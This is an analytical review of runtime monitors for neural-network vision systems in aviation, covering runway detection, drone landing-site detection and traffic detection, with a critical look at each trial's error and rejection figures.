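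In some of these errors the network finds no runway, and in others it draws a box in the wrong place. A pilot can notice the first kind but may not notice the second. Dario and colleagues count both as hazards, so the share of misleading answers is lower than 20.2%. Every image shows one runway. The network found 78.1% of the runways, and 86.9% of its boxes were correct, so it drew at most 0.9 boxes per image and must have drawn none on at least a tenth of the images. The 78.1% figure implies errors on at least 21.9% of images, slightly more than the reported total.

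They added three monitors:

- The conditions monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the approach cone. For example, the roll angle must be at most 10 degrees. The data included no weather reports, so this monitor can't detect fog.
- The image monitor measures brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the grey levels are) and the amount of edges. It rejects an image if any of these four values is extreme compared with the training images.
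- The box monitor checks values from the network's last layer before the output against those recorded for correct detections in training.

The image monitor applies a similarity check to the input, and the box monitor applies one to the network's response. The researchers report the first three columns of figures below as percentages of all test images. The last two columns are calculated from those three.

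| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors let through | Correct answers rejected | Share of rejections that stopped an error | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | – | 20.2% |
| Conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Box | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| Conditions and box | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% | 17.6% |
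| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% | 17.7% |

### Many rejections, almost the same error rate

With all three monitors, the system makes an error on 10.5% of images, down from 20.2%. But the monitors also reject about 41% of all images, and even rejecting images at random would reduce the number of errors. Among the images the monitors accept, the error rate falls only from 20.2% to about 17.7%.

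The image monitor contributed almost nothing to this improvement. It rejected about 420 images, and the network was wrong on about 90 of them, or 21%. If the images were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 18% to 26%, which includes the average error rate of 20.2%. Adding the image monitor to the other two removed a further 13% of the images, and the network was wrong on 17.6% of those. The error rate was the same among all the images the other two had accepted, so rejecting images at random would have done as well.

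In the earlier runway illustration, unfamiliar images were 300 times as likely as familiar ones to cause an error, but here they were only about 1.1 times as likely. A check can't help catch errors at any threshold if the network is no more likely to err on the rejected images than on the rest. A developer could still argue that the rejected images fall outside what the tests covered, but would need a better measure of similarity than four whole-image measurements, which would probably miss a solar farm. Dario and colleagues chose the method to illustrate the idea and note that more complex ones exist, so the result isn't evidence against better image checks.

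The monitor also rejected 19% of undamaged images. If the researchers had cut off the most extreme 1% at each end of all four ranges, it would have rejected at most 8% of the training images. The excess suggests that 22 runways don't represent how 79 others look, although the network handled the difference.

The conditions monitor's rejections are easier to justify because an approval would cover only the approach cone. The system would have to reject images taken outside the cone even though the network was almost as accurate there as inside it. An aircraft on a normal approach would also spend little time outside the cone, so the monitor would reject far fewer images than in this test.

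The box monitor did best, though it missed four fifths of the errors. The images it rejected were nearly twice as likely as the average image to involve an error, and it rejected fewer than half as many correct answers as either of the other monitors.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because a combination catches nearly as many errors as its members' separate catches added together. Each monitor catches about a fifth of the errors, and three combined caught 48%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because three monitors that each picked a fifth of the errors at random would together catch about half. The totals show that the monitors reject largely different images, but not that each one is suited to a particular kind of danger.

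The researchers judge that the monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use. The remaining error rate is an equally serious problem, although much of it comes from using a small network trained on few runways.

### Fog, blur and noise

In a second experiment, the researchers used software to damage the same 2,212 images in five ways, each at three strengths. The five kinds of damage were extra brightness, fog, random noise, defocus blur and frosted blur, which looks like a view through frosted glass. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the conditions monitor had nothing to detect. The table gives some results for the image monitor.

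| Damage | Error rate without a monitor | Images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Light fog | 24.2% | 40% | 26% |
| Strong fog | 29.3% | 95% | About 23% |
| Light noise | 31.9% | Almost 100% | Almost none accepted |
| Medium defocus blur | 42.1% | 100% | None accepted |
| Light frosted blur | 27.2% | 20% | 27% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 19% | 41% |
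| Strong frosted blur | 40.7% | 72% | 44% |

The monitor rejected nearly every image with noise or with medium or strong defocus blur. No wrong answer got through, but the system gave almost no answers at all. With light noise, the network would still have been right on 68% of the images. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for such damage because it is rare. Rejecting foggy images is easier to justify because fog is outside the system's permitted conditions. In fog, the image monitor serves as the weather sensor that the conditions monitor lacked.

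The monitor had a more dangerous weakness with frosted blur. At medium strength, the blur almost doubled the network's errors compared with clean images, but the monitor rejected no more images. The network was also less likely to be wrong on the images the monitor rejected than on those it accepted. A developer who tested only noise and defocus blur would have concluded that the monitor recognises when a camera is degraded.

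The box monitor caught between 6% and 34% of the errors on damaged images. It did worst on strong noise, where the network failed on 82% of the images. One likely reason is that it checks the values behind each box the network draws, and the network may draw none under heavy noise. Adding the box monitor to the image monitor made little difference on damaged images, except under mild damage and frosted blur. The box monitor was the better check on ordinary images but the worse one under heavy noise, so a developer who tested both on only one kind of image could easily pick the wrong one.

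### Detecting people at a landing site

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes flight tests at the German Aerospace Center. The intended application is an air taxi that must not land while anyone is standing on its landing site. The tests used a six-rotor drone in place of the air taxi and mannequins in place of people. A small neural network processed up to 15 images a second from a downward-facing camera to detect the mannequins.

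The researchers set narrower limits for the network than for the aircraft, based on the available training data and engineering judgement.

| Condition | Limits for the aircraft | Limits for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | Up to 45° either way | Up to 10° either way |
| Place | The airfield | Four overlapping areas of the airfield |

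A separate monitor checks each limit. The height monitor calculates the drone's height above the ground by subtracting the terrain height on a map from the drone's satellite-measured altitude. Height matters because a person seen from 80 metres covers only a quarter as many pixels as from 40 metres. The area limits serve partly as a similarity check, because they keep the drone over the plain background of the airfield and away from trees, streets and cars that would make the images harder to interpret.

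Another monitor, on which Dario and colleagues based their image monitor, measures brightness, saturation, entropy and edges. It can also use the Mahalanobis distance to check whether the combination of these values is unusual. A switch marks the network's answer as trustworthy only if no monitor flags a problem.

The drone made twelve flights in October 2022 and recorded 6,993 images. On six flights, the researchers deliberately exceeded at least one limit, for instance by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. They then labelled 587 randomly chosen images, which contained 684 mannequins.

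| | All flights | Within the limits on height, speed and angle |
|---|---|---|
| Mannequins the network found | 51% | 87% |
| Detections that were correct | 74% | 96% |

This is the clearest benefit in any of these trials, and it came from checking three numbers without analysing the images. Its size partly reflects the researchers' choice of flights, half of which broke a limit. An air taxi that rarely broke one would gain less. Torens and colleagues don't report how many correct detections the limits excluded, so the result can't be compared directly with the 15.9% lost to the conditions monitor in the runway experiment.

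Even within the limits, the network missed 13% of the mannequins. The researchers point out that an aircraft could hover for a few seconds and take several images. If misses were independent, the chance of missing the same person in ten images would be 0.13¹⁰, or about one in a billion. But a person who is hard to see in one image, perhaps because of dark clothes on dark ground, will usually be hard to see in the next, so the real chance could be many times higher.

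The height limit is also a problem because every landing has to pass below 20 metres. At an assumed descent rate of 2 metres per second, the network would be outside its limits for the last ten seconds, when a person who walked onto the site would be in most danger. The system would need another way to monitor the site, or a network trained on images from lower heights.

For the last flight, the researchers stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a damaged camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy were much the same as on normal flights, but the edge measurement was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it. Any threshold between these values would have recognised every blurred image without a false alarm. However, the researchers found this gap by studying the recordings afterwards, and they tested only one kind of blur. In the runway experiment, a monitor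 that also measured edges missed most of the images with frosted blur, possibly because jumbling neighbouring pixels leaves many edges in the image.

In these tests, the monitors weren't connected to the autopilot, and a person on the ground saw their results drawn on the video. In the researchers' design for an air taxi, a warning light would come on and a counter would show the pilot how many images the system had rejected in the last 30 seconds. The researchers leave open whether the network may resume work after a violation. Allowing this could make the system switch back and forth near a limit, but otherwise one brief violation would end the network's use for the flight.

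### Daedalean's traffic detector and landing system

In their second joint project, which ended in 2021, Daedalean and EASA analysed how to monitor a camera system that looks for other aircraft. Cima and colleagues proposed three kinds of monitor: limits on conditions such as altitude and time of day, measurements of image quality, and a learned detector for unusual images. The German Aerospace Center later flew monitors similar to the first two.

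Their main addition was to measure image quality separately in different parts of the picture. A distant helicopter may cover one pixel of a 12-megapixel image. The whole picture can have normal brightness and contrast even when the dark hillside behind the helicopter makes it impossible to see. They also warned against correcting an unusual image before checking it, because software can brighten a dark picture enough to pass the brightness check but can't restore the missing detail.

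Warning the crew that the detector has failed is valuable even when it restores no function. In the project's hazard analysis, a detector failure is minor if the crew know about it, but hazardous if they don't and another aircraft is on a collision course. For large airplanes, the allowed probability of a hazardous failure is 10,000 times lower than that of a minor one, although smaller aircraft have different limits. The classification assumes that pilots keep looking out of the window as carefully as they would without the system.

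Cima and colleagues asked developers to calculate how often the monitors would miss unfamiliar images, but the public analysis of the traffic detector doesn't include this rate. They also doubted that a monitor could compensate for a weak network, because even a perfect monitor would only reveal the network's frequent failures without making it perform its function. The runway experiment supports this, since the image monitor stopped every error under strong noise by rejecting every image.

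A network's response to an unfamiliar object can be hard to predict. In one test, a network trained to detect aircraft labelled a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included a helicopter whose rotor stands on a triangular, cone-like mast. A check on the network's internal features might have accepted the cone for the same reason.

Daedalean also built a landing system, which it tested with the FAA in Florida in March 2021. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) reports eighteen approaches over two flights in a Cessna. One network finds the runway, and a group of four others works out its geometry from a small cut-out of the image. Strong disagreement among the four is a sign that the image is unfamiliar. Other monitors check the aircraft's rough position and the quality of the image.

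The flights produced real unfamiliar cases with quite different outcomes:

- The system guided the aircraft well on all three approaches to one runway that was absent from its training data, despite glare from a low sun.
- On two approaches to another new runway, a parallel runway came into view first. The system's uncertainty became very high and it gave no guidance.
- After sunset, on the final landing, the network found no runway and the system stayed off. FAA pilots noted that they could still see the runway in evening conditions when the system could not.
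- While cruising between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway.

The new runway in glare is a real case that corresponds to the invented snow image, and the river corresponds to the solar farm. A position check could reject the river without examining the picture, because a database would show whether a runway could be in view from that position. But the database can be wrong. On one approach, it gave an inaccurate runway width, which made the system underestimate its distance and altitude. Comparing the picture with training images would not reveal this error.

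These cases are informative because they were not generated by software, but there are too few to estimate a failure rate reliably. Even eighteen approaches without a problem would show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate for such approaches is below about 15%.

### Checking whether the network has found a runway

In 2026, Valentin and colleagues tested their monitor, which checks for the features a landing network normally relies on. The network had a median error of 1.9 pixels on new images, but its mean error was 4.4 pixels because it did much worse on some hidden or partly visible runways.

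For each image, the monitor records which of 512 features are present and calculates the probability that the image is usable:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + … + β₅₁₂a₅₁₂

Each a is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. Keeping b at or below zero and every β at or above zero means that features count as missing by default and can only help an image pass. With invented values of −3 for b and 1.5 for the β of each of three features, an image with all three features gets a probability of 82% and an image with only one gets 18%.

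The researchers trained this monitor on two groups of pictures, usable and unusable, cut from the same landing images. The usable pictures contained the runway. In the unusable ones, all four corners of the runway lay outside the picture, so the network had no correct answer to give. After training, only about 34 features had any weight. When tested on random pairs of one usable and one unusable picture held back from training, the monitor gave the usable picture the higher probability 96% of the time.

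A check with a figure of 96% can still miss many unusable pictures, because the figure isn't a rejection rate. If the scores in both groups followed normal curves of equal width, a threshold that rejected 1% of usable pictures would catch about 56% of the unusable ones, and a threshold that rejected 5% would catch about 80%. The real curves may differ, which would change these percentages.

The test represents a plausible failure. A landing system of this type first cuts out the part of the image that should contain the runway, and Balduzzi and colleagues name cut-outs without a runway as an important kind of unfamiliar input. But Valentin and colleagues tested only whether the monitor could detect a missing runway, which is easier than detecting that the network has misplaced the corners of one that is present. They also trained the monitor on examples of the failure it had to detect, which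 wouldn't be possible for a danger that nobody foresaw. The researchers associate about a fifth of the features it selected with the style of particular image sources, so its output may depend partly on colours or textures that would differ in images from a real camera.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), instead checks whether the points the network outputs are consistent with the known geometry of the runway. The researchers simulated errors by moving the network's predicted points at the far end of the runway by 184 metres, and their test statistic separated these cases from normal ones. This check needs no comparison with training data and could catch errors on familiar images. It would be less likely to detect an error that shifted all the points together, because they could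 still form the shape of the runway.

### How far the trials resemble operation

The headline figures can't be ranked, because each trial used a different definition of an unfamiliar input and a different measure of success.

| Trial | What counted as unfamiliar | Where it came from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario and colleagues, clean images | Extreme values of four image properties | New runways in synthetic images | 21% of rejections stopped an error, against an average error rate of 20% |
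| Dario and colleagues, damaged images | Fog, blur, noise and brightness | Software | 19% to 100% of images rejected |
| Torens and colleagues, flight limits | Unusual height, speed or camera angle | Real flights, on purpose | Mannequins found rose from 51% to 87% |
| Torens and colleagues, tape | A blurred lens | A real flight, on purpose | Edge measurement separated all images |
| Balduzzi and colleagues | New runways, glare, dusk and a river | Real flights, partly by chance | Individual cases |
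| Valentin and colleagues | No runway in the picture | Cut from ordinary landing images | 96% of pairs ranked correctly |

Damaging images with software let Dario and colleagues compare the same 2,212 scenes with and without fog, knowing the correct answer each time, which is impossible on a real approach. But the experimenter chooses how strong the damage is and how many images have it, so the results can show that a monitor reacts to a certain kind of fog, not how often an airline would meet it. Real weather may also look different, for example by hiding only the far end of a runway.

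The tape and the deliberate violations of the flight limits were physical changes recorded by a real camera, so they are better evidence about a working aircraft. However, the researchers had anticipated each of them. Only the river and the traffic cone were unexpected, and two cases are too few to estimate how often a check would detect unforeseen objects. Detecting such objects is the main reason to use a similarity check in addition to ordinary limits.

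The effect of a rejection on the landing is also largely unknown, because Dario and colleagues treated every image as a separate case. If the 41% of images that were rejected were scattered evenly through an approach, a tracking program might bridge the gaps using the images before and after. If they came mostly from certain runways, the system might work normally at one airport and be unavailable for the whole approach at another. The average rejection rate would be the same either way, so a developer would need results from complete approaches, with the fallback connected, to find out which applies.
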